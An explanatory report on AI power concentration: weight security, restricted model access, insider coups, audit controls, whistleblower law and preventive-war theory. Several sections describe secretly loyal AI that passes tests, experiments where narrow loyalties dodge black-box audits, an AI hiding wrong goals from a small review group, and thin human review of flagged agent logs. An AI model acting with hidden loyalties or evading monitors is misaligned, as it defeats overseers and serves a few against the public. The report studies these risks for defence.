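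Careful design could reduce the danger. For example, the project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and the law could restrict its right to lobby or buy into media companies. But Forethought points out that a government can reverse such rules more easily than it can undo real competition. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good, but it names several ways in which this could be wrong, including that it may be possible to secure only a single project.

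The main objection to the verdict is that several projects with similar models are together no more secure than the weakest, because a thief needs to break into only one of them. More people also know the secrets. Suppose that each of four projects independently has a 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then 34 per cent (1 − 0.9^4). On these invented figures, a single project is safer unless attackers' stronger motive to target it raises its risk above 34 per cent. To bring the combined risk of the four projects down to 10 per cent, each would have to reduce its own to about 2.6 per cent.

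The objection is weaker when the projects are unequal. A thief who breaks into the least secure one gets only that project's model, which may be well behind the best. A common minimum security standard would also make the least secure project harder to break into, if the government could enforce it. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government could not secure several projects, but they say they aren't experts on this.

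They also suggest a way to limit the leading project's advantage without merging projects. The leader could be required to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell the weights of models that took a tenth of the effective computing power. More organisations could then use strong AI while the best weights stayed in one place. But the weights it sold could be stolen from any buyer.

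### Who got Mythos Preview

A company can limit who uses a model even when its weights are secure. For example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general sale. Fortune (2026) reports that the company did so partly because the model was so good at getting past cybersecurity defences that Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release.

Anthropic gave access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, which Mosk (2026) describes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*. The twelve launch partners included Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic chose organisations whose software much of the economy relies on, and gave them the model to find flaws in their own and open-source code. Over 40 other organisations got access at launch, and roughly 150 more,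 in over 15 countries, got it in June. Chinese and Russian companies could not join, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. Independent security researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws in other people's software, did not get access either.

Mosk used public records of software flaws to measure what the partners gained. Compared with Chinese technology firms, the partners more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the partners' disclosed flaws within a month, and that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. Outside researchers who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products.

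The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic picked the partners and Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules, but it is unusually direct evidence that restricted access helps those who have it. The researchers' move to other software may have spread some of the benefit, but firms without the model did not get the same protection. Mosk compares the arrangement to an export control, except that a private company decides who gets access.

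In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse. Fortune reports that customers criticised the company for quietly downgrading some of their requests, and that it changed course. The US government objected to the release itself. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if users could easily get around the safeguards, the model might pose the kind of national security risk that would justify intervention. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, calls the intervention a White House shutdown.

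Anthropic then objected, warning that government action of this kind could halt every new release by every frontier company if it became standard. Gizmodo was unsympathetic, noting that Anthropic had advertised the danger of these models and then put one on sale to ordinary subscribers two months later. Both the company that limited access to the strongest models in April and the government that did so in June acted because of what users might do with them. Better protection against theft would not have removed either concern.

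### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced two measures that press reports sometimes treated as one. The first is a pause on general release of new frontier models until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that try to block dangerous requests and answers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports the pause.

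The second measure is Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. The main purpose of the delay was to give Anthropic time to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Existing models stayed on sale, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

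During the release pause, customers cannot use a model that Anthropic already has, so its own staff could gain an advantage over everyone else, although the company said it had also limited internal use of one frontier model during testing. The pretraining delay, by contrast, sets Anthropic back relative to its competitors. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If they are that close, a leader that stops to improve its security narrows its lead, at least for a while.

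Critics mostly thought that Anthropic was doing too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with several of Amodei's legislative proposals but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have moved on to later training stages anyway.

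Better misuse filters should eventually let more people use a model, because a developer that can block dangerous requests has less reason to refuse everyone. Anthropic improves the filters in its 2025 safeguards by paying outsiders to find ways round them, generating artificial attacks similar to those it finds, and retraining the filters on the results. However, the filters sometimes interfere with legitimate requests.

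Protection against theft usually has no direct effect on customers, who can query a model without access to its weights. That could change at SL5, the highest security level. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether companies could still serve models at all under SL5. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes an isolated network for development, training and internal use, which customers could not reach over the internet. The draft assumes that the most valuable use of a frontier model will be to automate the company's own research. A company could still sell weaker models, but if the draft were adopted in this form, outsiders might have no access to the best ones.

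### Leaving security to a few firms

West objects to the idea that large technology firms should be responsible for everyone's security. They took on that role partly because good security is expensive, requiring equipment and scarce engineers. But they secured what helped them sell products, such as online payments, and kept collecting their users' data. After researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in software that much of the web relied on, the firms paid into a fund to maintain that software. West says the money came in moments of crisis and was never enough.

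West sees the same pattern in AI, where the leading companies employ their own safety teams and produce much of the safety research. They also want to sell AI agents, which need wide access to people's data and freedom to act on their behalf. West wants testing by people independent of the companies, penalties for products that fall short, and lasting funding for shared software so that it does not depend on the generosity of technology firms. She thinks well-documented open projects could set the standard because outsiders can inspect them, although she accepts that people won't be able to fully predict a model's behaviour by inspecting it.

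The usual reply is that weak security gives power to thieves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip a model of its safeguards and redistribute it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that now encourage companies to be careful. Theft would not necessarily spread power widely either, because unless the thief published the weights, the main beneficiary would probably be a state or a criminal group.

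This reply is a good argument against leaving weights unprotected, but West does not propose that. Her complaint is mainly about who judges whether AI products are safe for their users. A company wants to protect its weights for its own sake, so the conflict of interest she describes is weaker for weight security, though it doesn't disappear. IFP gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor for use in a future war. The backdoor wouldn't affect the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has too little reason to look for it.

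A developer can protect its weights strongly and still allow independent scrutiny. Anthropic now gives outside evaluators from organisations such as METR and SecureBio "employee-like access" to its models, according to CyberScoop. Each outsider with access is another person a spy could recruit, but a few vetted evaluators add far less risk than publishing the weights would.

### Chips, staff and security

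The price of chips now keeps far more organisations out of frontier AI than security does. The cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown by about 3.5 times a year since 2020, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). On that trend, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Chips account for roughly half to two-thirds of development costs and research staff for another quarter to a half, so security at today's levels is unlikely to be a large share.

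High costs need not lead to a monopoly. Forethought observes that if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two projects could split the market and both make money. Extra security raises the cost of entry, so the market can support fewer projects, but SL5 would have to be very expensive to leave room for only one.

Security could become a larger share of the cost of building advanced AI over time. The cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has been falling by a factor of about four each year, according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $6 million in two years, and many more organisations could afford it. If a law still required a $50 million security programme for any model of that ability, security would cost about eight times as much as training.

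If security requirements applied only to models built with more than a fixed amount of computing power, small developers could eventually build a given model without expensive security, because building it would take less computing power each year. But a model that was dangerous enough to need strong protection two years earlier might be just as dangerous once anyone could steal it.

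## Does secrecy help insiders seize power, or does security stop them?

Competition between companies only partly protects against an abuse of power inside one of them. The head of a leading AI company, or a president with control over one, might use its models to take over a country. Security can help them by keeping their actions secret, but it can also stop them by controlling who may use or change a model.

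### How a small group could take power

The fullest account is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They begin by noting that even dictators need other people. A general needs soldiers to attempt a coup, and a president needs police and officials to jail opponents, and any of these people may refuse or warn others. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have coups, because their soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same.

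Advanced AI could replace the people who might refuse to help a leader seize power. The leader could staff a company, a ministry or an army with AI systems that obey one person, even if nobody designed those systems for a coup. Davidson and his co-authors imagine a company that trains the AI systems it uses as engineers to follow any legal instruction, because managers think further ethical limits would harm productivity. The chief executive could then order those systems to do something dangerous that no law yet forbids.

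Secret loyalties in AI systems would extend a leader's control to institutions that someone else runs. An army might buy AI systems that pass all its tests but serve the head of the company that made them. Forethought's researchers think company leaders are the most likely to benefit, because a chief executive with an obedient AI workforce could have it build in a secret loyalty without any human engineer knowing.

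A few people could also keep the strongest models for themselves and use them to design weapons or outmanoeuvre political opponents who have much weaker AI. This could work even if the army and the government used little AI.

All of this assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as hacking, strategy and weapons development, well beyond the models of April 2025, when the paper appeared. The argument is a reasoned forecast, and nobody is known to have attempted such a coup. But AI has already taken over much of the work inside AI companies. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that AI agents write more than 90 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. The agents led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still set the broad direction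 and decide whether to release a model.

### Exclusive access on security grounds

A company that restricts a dangerous model may shut out most of its employees as well as the public. The limits might not apply to the chief executive, who could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use to save time or reduce legal risk. A head of state could make the same demand, citing national security. Forethought expects that employees would struggle to prevent this even if they wanted to, partly because the security concern is real.

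Until recently, companies also had a practical reason to share their best models internally, because many researchers needed them for their work. That reason weakens as AI takes over the research. Eventually, a handful of executives might be the only people who use the strongest models or know how good they are.

Davidson and his co-authors compare the risks of giving a dangerous capability to different numbers of people. If everyone has it, so do terrorists and hostile states, but if only one person has it, the risk of a coup is very high. They prefer to share it among several independent parties who can watch one another. For example, hacking skills would go first to the people who protect critical systems, under close monitoring, while skill at political strategy would normally go to the public, or at least to all the main parties. Security that keeps a model from outsiders fits this arrangement,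 as long as it doesn't also keep the model from everyone except the person in charge.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret training

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that secrecy raises the risk of both a seizure of power and a loss of human control over AI. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), an essay for the AI Futures Project, he predicts that the builders of the first AGI will hide it for months while they use it to speed up their own research. He guessed that companies already waited three to nine months after first having a new capability to announce it. They would have more to fear from announcing AGI, which could cause a public backlash, spur competitors to move faster or bring an order to stop.

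Perhaps a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. The leaders would consult few outside experts, because any of them might leak. Kokotajlo thinks so few people could easily miss a system that had the wrong goals and was able to hide them.

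If the system did have the goals its builders intended, the same small group would control it. Kokotajlo doesn't assume these people start out with bad intentions. They might ask the AI how to avoid a trial over reckless decisions they had already made, and find that keeping power was their safest course.

Kokotajlo also gives a reason why a government might not step in. If a company kept the president uninformed, a whistleblower could alert the White House. He therefore expects the company to involve the president early and ask for help keeping the technology from China. After that, an employee who raised the alarm would look like a traitor.

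Kokotajlo once thought openness would make the race to AGI worse. He now believes that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that China would find out about a secret American project, just as the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project while Congress did not. He proposes a compromise in which the company protects the weights but publishes what its best internal models can do and why it thinks they are safe. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access, and employees could criticise the safety case in public without permission. He accepts that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, and says he isn't confident about the details.

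METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) supports part of the argument. It points out that tests before release cannot catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. Later events fit his prediction less well. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview while withholding it from general sale, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their research is now done by AI. However, Pistillo and colleagues describe these disclosures as voluntary and sporadic, with each company choosing its own measures. A company that reached AGI could stop publishing these figures.

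### Compartmentalisation

Compartmentalisation limits the damage one spy or careless employee can do, but it also reduces the number of people who can notice and report an abuse. Suppose each person who sees clear evidence of wrongdoing has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. If 200 people see the evidence, a report is almost certain. If ten see it, the chance of at least one report is 40 per cent (1 − 0.95^10), and with three it is 14 per cent.

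The same arithmetic shows why security staff like small groups. If each person with access has a 1 per cent chance of passing secrets to a foreign state, the chance of at least one leak is 87 per cent with 200 people and just under 10 per cent with ten. These figures are invented, and in practice people's choices affect one another. For example, people may complain because a colleague did, or a whole team may stay silent after one member is dismissed.

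Compartments also make evidence harder to recognise. An engineer might see nothing odd in a request that would look alarming next to another team's instructions. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) want companies to split the work of filtering training data among separate teams, so that no insider understands all the defences. They note that this concentrates power among the few researchers who do know the whole process.

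Separation of duties also divides work between teams, but it limits what people can do alone rather than what they know. One team might write the training code, another approve it and a third run it. Forethought recommends that different human teams control different stages even after AI could do all the work. The chief executive of a compartmentalised project may be the only person who sees all of it, but if duties are properly separated, even they need other people's agreement to act.

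A project can tell outsiders about such arrangements without helping attackers much. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025), security researchers have for decades rejected the idea that hiding how a system works protects it from attack. A rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights should still work when everyone knows about it. Weights and algorithmic insights are different, because they are what a thief wants to steal.

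### Controls that bind the chief executive

Banerjee and Aarne consider executives an especially difficult kind of insider because they can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence the reviews that might expose them. They cite Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as examples of what happens when leaders have power without accountability.

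AI companies can require two people to approve changes to the training data and the use of new models, as well as access to the weights. This gives little protection if the chief executive can choose or dismiss the second person, so at least one approver should answer to somebody else, such as an independent board.

Tamper-evident logs record who did what, in a form that reveals any later deletion or change. Keeping a copy outside the company makes them harder to destroy. But someone has to read the logs, and AI agents now produce far more records than people can check. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's figures that automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, of which staff read about 50. That is one in 2,000 flagged records, and at most about one in a million of all records. They are concerned about AI agents that pursue their own goals, but an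 executive who used AI agents to do something improper would benefit from the same shortage of human readers.

Staff can also take a digital fingerprint of a finished model, a short code calculated from its weights, and store it in several places. If anyone later alters or replaces the model, its code will no longer match the stored copies. A fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty the model already had when training finished. During training the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed version to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne say that checking for tampering at that stage needs more research.

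Independent auditors can look for what these measures miss. Forethought wants them to examine the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the code and its change history. If a company refuses, its own staff could do the deeper audit while outsiders do a more limited one, but the chief executive could then pressure the staff.

All these controls slow research, and a determined leader might remove them. Davidson and his co-authors still expect them to help. Some leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, and the controls make one less likely. A leader who removed an established safeguard would also have to explain why, which is harder if the safeguard has few drawbacks.

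### The evidence on secret loyalties

The evidence on secret loyalties comes from experiments and one ambiguous case. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, say that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models. They also cite the case of a publicly available model, Grok 4, which in July 2025 looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, the head of its developer, xAI, before answering some political questions. The company called the behaviour unintended, so it may be undisclosed favouritism rather than a plot.

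The most direct test is in Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). They made small models that favoured one politician in narrow circumstances, then tried to expose this loyalty by questioning the models from outside. Five standard techniques found nothing when the auditor didn't know whom the model favoured, and at best succeeded 17 per cent of the time when the auditor did. Screening the training data worked better, although it became less precise when the suspicious examples were rarer.

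These models were far simpler than an AI that could scheme on someone's behalf for years. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the awareness and independence to do this, but might soon have them. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, points out that training can produce behaviour nobody intended, so a model might not reliably serve the leaders who secretly wanted its loyalty. That could discourage them from trying, but a failed attempt might still leave a dangerous model in use.

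The experiment counts against secrecy because the checks that worked best required access that a secretive company would probably refuse. It also supports strict controls on training data, since auditors can examine a record of what went into a model.

### One project, two designs

A company with a very capable model and strong defences against foreign spies could organise its security in two ways. In the first, the head of security reports only to the chief executive, who controls the logs and can exempt anyone from the rules. In the second, the building, network and encryption are the same, but an outside body holds a copy of the logs, the board appoints one of the two people who must approve sensitive actions, and independent auditors can inspect the model and its training data.

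| Abuse | Security answers only to the chief executive | Independent logs and auditors |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign spy copies the weights | Security staff have a good chance of noticing | About the same |
| A researcher tampers with training data | Security staff may notice, and have no reason to hide it | Auditors get a second chance to notice |
| The chief executive uses an unrestricted model for private political ends | Only people who depend on the chief executive may know | The outside body can see the use, but perhaps not its purpose |
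| The chief executive orders a secret loyalty | Perhaps nobody notices, if AI does the work | The second approver or the auditors may notice, but could miss it |
| The chief executive, the board and the auditors conspire | Only a whistleblower could reveal it | Only a whistleblower could reveal it |

The two designs might get the same rating on RAND's scale, which measures protection against theft. They differ mainly when the threat is the person at the top. An attempt to escape the controls is also easier to see in the second design, because a gap in the outside copy of the logs would need explaining.

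Auditors add more to the risk of a leak when fewer people already have access. On the invented figures used earlier, adding ten auditors to 200 people with access raises the chance of a leak from 87 to 88 per cent. Adding ten to a group of ten nearly doubles it, from just under 10 to 18 per cent. The most secretive projects therefore have the strongest security reason to refuse auditors, but they also have the fewest employees who could notice an abuse. They could reduce the added risk by having auditors work on site and take nothing away.

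Neither design deals well with a president who demands private access. The auditors might see the access in the logs, but if the project is classified, the government could forbid them to tell anyone. Forethought therefore wants legislators from all major parties to take part in oversight, along with the courts if the project is centralised.

### What whistleblower and disclosure rules require

Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 showed how contracts can keep employees quiet. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then complained that ordinary whistleblower law protects reports of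 illegal conduct, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

California's SB 53 partly fills that gap. It bans any contract or policy that stops employees from disclosing a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. Employees may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who have authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the board every quarter what employees have reported through it.

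The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several gaps in the law. SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law only if their jobs involve managing the risk of serious incidents. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, although the employee can also sue for damages.

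The definition of catastrophic risk matters more for a seizure of power. It covers a model that helps to make weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. It leaves out cyberattacks directed by a person, however large. An employee who discovered that the chief executive was using AI to prepare a coup would probably have to show that someone had broken the law.

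SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own published safety framework, and any employee may report a violation. If the framework promised two-person approval and outside logs, employees might be able to report that someone had secretly bypassed them, even before anyone could prove what the chief executive intended.

The outside auditors in the second design would have less protection than the staff. An earlier version of SB 53 protected contractors, but lawmakers removed that protection, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The same amendments exempted risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure rules. Developers send confidential summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so officials may know about a powerful unreleased model when the public does not.

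New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency and incident reporting by frontier developers, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Federal whistleblower protection designed for AI was still only a proposal in August 2026. The leading bill would cover AI security vulnerabilities as well as violations of the law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, think the bill meets most of the requirements of a strong law but could leave out contracted evaluators and employees who report violations of state AI law.

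Outside inspection is moving faster. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. How well these auditors could detect a secret loyalty will depend on what the companies let them inspect. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would go further by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and public use. These evaluators could be a strong check on a chief executive, but a weaker one on a president who wanted the models for private ends, because they would work for the executive branch.

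## When do states attack to stop a rival from gaining power?

No institution can make a powerful state keep a promise to its rival in the way that auditors, courts and legislatures can sometimes hold a company or a president to one. Political scientists have built simple models of how this lack of enforcement can lead to war, which help to show when a state that trails in AI might attack the leader.

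### Why states fight when both will lose by it

War destroys lives and wealth, so if two states could foresee how a war would end, both would be better off agreeing to a similar outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach such an agreement, and found two convincing answers.

One reason states attack is that leaders have private information about their own forces, which they have reason to hide or exaggerate. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia was sure that it could beat Japan and refused to make real concessions. Japan's chief of staff thought his country had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once, partly because Japanese intelligence had a clear picture of Russian weaknesses. Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it simply claimed to be strong, and a convincing explanation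 would have revealed the plan of attack. A state with a powerful secret AI system might have the same difficulty, because proving what the system can do could help a rival counter it.

Fearon also explains war as a commitment problem. A rising state can promise to be generous later if its rival doesn't attack now, but nobody can enforce that promise, so the rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

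Fearon argues that a declining state may attack because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States after it seized Kuwait in 1990, for example, but control of more Gulf oil would have given it great bargaining power. The states in Fearon's model understand each other's motives perfectly, so better diplomacy would not remove the problem.

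### A worked example

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately. The example below follows his model of preventive war, with invented numbers:

- Two states divide a prize worth 100 points every year, such as territory or influence.
- Either state can start a war. The winner takes the whole prize for ever, but the fighting permanently destroys a fifth of it.
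- The rising state has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year and an 80 per cent chance from next year on. Both sides know this.
- Each year the declining state proposes a division, and the rising state accepts it or fights.
- Both value next year's points at 90 per cent of this year's, which makes a steady income worth ten times its yearly amount.

If the declining state attacks now, it has a 70 per cent chance of winning the 80 points a year that survive the war, which is worth an average of 56 points a year, or 560 in total. If it waits, it can at best keep all 100 points this year. From next year, the rising state could expect 64 points a year from a war (0.8 × 80) and will accept no less, which leaves 36 a year for the declining state. Waiting is worth at most 424 in total (100 + 0.9 × 360), so the declining state attacks.

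Both states would do better than in a war if they permanently split the points 65 to 35. The declining state would get 650 in total instead of 560, and the rising state would get 350 instead of 240. But the rising state cannot commit to accepting 35 points every year when it could get 64 by fighting.

Now suppose the same change takes five years, and the rising state's chance of winning increases by 10 percentage points a year. The declining state can keep the whole prize for those five years, because the rising state does better by waiting than by fighting while it is weak. Waiting is now worth 622 points to the declining state, more than the 560 it would get from war, so neither side attacks.

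For very patient states, Powell's condition for war in the one-step version is:

shift in power × (1 − share destroyed) > share destroyed

If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the rising state's chance of winning has to jump by more than 25 percentage points for its rival to attack, and by more than 67 if war destroys two-fifths. For the somewhat less patient states in the example, the jump has to be about 31 points when war destroys a fifth.

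These results depend on who makes the offers. Powell has the declining state make them, so after the shift it keeps everything the two states save by not fighting. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes the demands and leaves its rival no better off than a war would. The declining state in the example would then attack even if the shift took five years, because waiting a year would be worth only 532 points to it (100 + 0.9 × 480). A slow shift makes peace easier, but the declining state also needs a reasonable share of the savings from avoiding war.

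### Other routes to war

An advantage from striking first can have a similar effect, because a state that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of a prize worth 100 points a year, and one state would win 70 per cent of the time if it struck first and 40 per cent if its rival did. That state could expect 56 points a year from striking first (0.7 × 80), and its rival could expect 48 from doing the same (0.6 × 80). These add up to 104, so no division of the 100 points can give both states as much as they expect from striking first.

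Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has started wars on its own. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about that advantage, but those views did not lead them to treat war as unavoidable. He thinks preventive motives matter more, and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Other causes usually contributed as well. In 1914, fear of growing Russian power made German leaders much more willing to risk a war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

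Powell adds that keeping up with a rival can cost more in the long run than fighting it. If a state had to spend 15 points a year forever to deter an attack, and that spending had a present value of 150 points, it might prefer a war that cost 100 and ended the rivalry. A trailing state might reason this way if it could not copy the leader's AI and had to match the leader's spending on chips and research instead.

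All these models treat each state as a single decision-maker. Powell relaxes that assumption and shows that leaders may choose a war their country would do better to avoid, if winning it would help them stay in power.

### Hidden projects and defensive steps

In the worked example, the rising state gains power whatever anyone does. Real states often choose to gain power by investing in weapons. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) examines what happens when a rival may not see the investment. If the rival can see it, the rival can deter it by threatening to attack as soon as the work begins. If the rival can't see it, a state may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the result when it is too late to stop. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a project exists.

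Suspicion of a secret programme can endanger a state that does not have one. Suppose a government truthfully says that it has no project to build superintelligence, but its data centres are closed to foreigners and its leading researchers have stopped publishing. A rival would see much the same signs if the government were lying.

Civilian and military uses of AI are particularly hard to tell apart. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe point out that the two are closely integrated and often work in the same way. An inspector would need extensive access to a country's military and economic secrets to distinguish them. Nuclear programmes use more specialised facilities, which are easier to observe.

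Transparency keeps the peace in Debs and Monteiro's model only because the threat of attack is credible. MAIM, the proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, relies on a similar threat. Learning more about a rival can also make war more likely. Powell gives the example of Britain, which went to war in 1939 after becoming increasingly confident that it could not accept what Hitler wanted.

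Secrecy and hardening can also create a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. A government might bury a data centre only to protect it from sabotage. But burying it would also protect a project aimed at dominating other countries, and a rival would lose a way of stopping such a project. If the rival responds by building more missiles or speeding up its own AI programme, the first government has new reasons for concern.

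Fearon argues that the security dilemma does not fully explain war. It can explain why two states arm against each other, but they could still negotiate instead of fighting. Explaining why they fight also requires identifying what stops them from reaching a deal, such as hidden information or a promise that nobody can enforce.

### A simple decision rule

The considerations so far can be put into a rough rule. A state attacks if

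q × L > C

where q is the chance that the attack works, L is the loss it would avert, and C is its expected cost, including retaliation and escalation. All three are the leaders' own estimates, which may be badly wrong.

L includes only the loss that the attack would prevent. Bombing a data centre might only delay a rival by a year. L is even smaller if the attacker isn't sure that a dangerous project exists. For example, a loss of 200 points counts as 60 if leaders think there is a 30 per cent chance that the project is real.

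The figures below are invented:

| Possible attack | q | L | q × L | C | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage that causes a short delay | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Air strike on the main data centres | 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 150 | No |
| The same air strike, if leaders expect the rival to dominate them completely | 0.6 | 400 | 240 | 150 | Yes |

Sabotage can be worthwhile when open war is not, partly because the victim may not know whom to punish. Karl Mueller, who also contributed to the 2025 collection, makes this point about sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations. The last two rows differ only in what the leaders believe is at stake, but they would reject the attack in one case and order it in the other.

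The rule leaves out alternatives to attacking, such as building better AI or accepting a deal. A rival that sees an attack coming can offer concessions, which reduce L if the threatened state believes they will last. Fearon observes that a rising state may even want to give away some sources of its strength. In nineteenth-century Europe, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains. Sharing access to advanced AI might serve the same purpose, though the recipient could use that access to become more dangerous itself.

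### RAND's assessment of the AGI race

Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They ask what rapid progress towards AGI would mean for relations between states, and do not try to predict whether AGI will arrive.

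Their framework has four main variables:

1. The characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power.
2. How effective different preventive strategies would be.
3. How much those strategies would cost.
4. How inevitable conflict with the rival seems, whether as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

Effectiveness corresponds to q in the rule, and costs to C. The other two variables together determine L. A state might feel little alarm at a huge gain in power by a close ally but find a smaller gain by an enemy intolerable.

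Burdette and Demelash used three scenarios to examine how these pressures might lead to war. They concluded that war is unlikely, but that a preventive attack is more likely to come from a state trying to preserve its AGI monopoly against a rival that is close to getting AGI than from a trailing state trying to stop the leader from gaining a monopoly.

That weakens the attack argument, in which the trailing state strikes. The decision rule may explain the difference. A state that already has AGI knows roughly what AGI is worth and might be able to use it to improve an attack's chances. A trailing state has to act on a forecast, against an opponent that may already be stronger.

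The RAND conclusions are based on structured judgement rather than measurement. The framework makes it harder for analysts to overlook a reason for or against attacking, but they cannot use it to calculate how likely leaders are to believe a forecast about AGI, or how likely a limited strike is to grow into a larger war. Even an unlikely war can be a serious risk if it might involve nuclear powers.

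Leaders' beliefs about AI have a large effect on the risk of an attack. According to the study, as quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever reaches it first. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, since telling leaders how powerful AI could become might make them more willing to attack. He says most people would still choose to inform them.

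### Nuclear deterrence

Fearon returned to the subject in 2025 with "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", an essay for a collection that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The essay argues that AGI will probably not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. According to the collection's editors, Kreps and colleagues, he thinks AGI will not provide a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, or a perfect defence against them.

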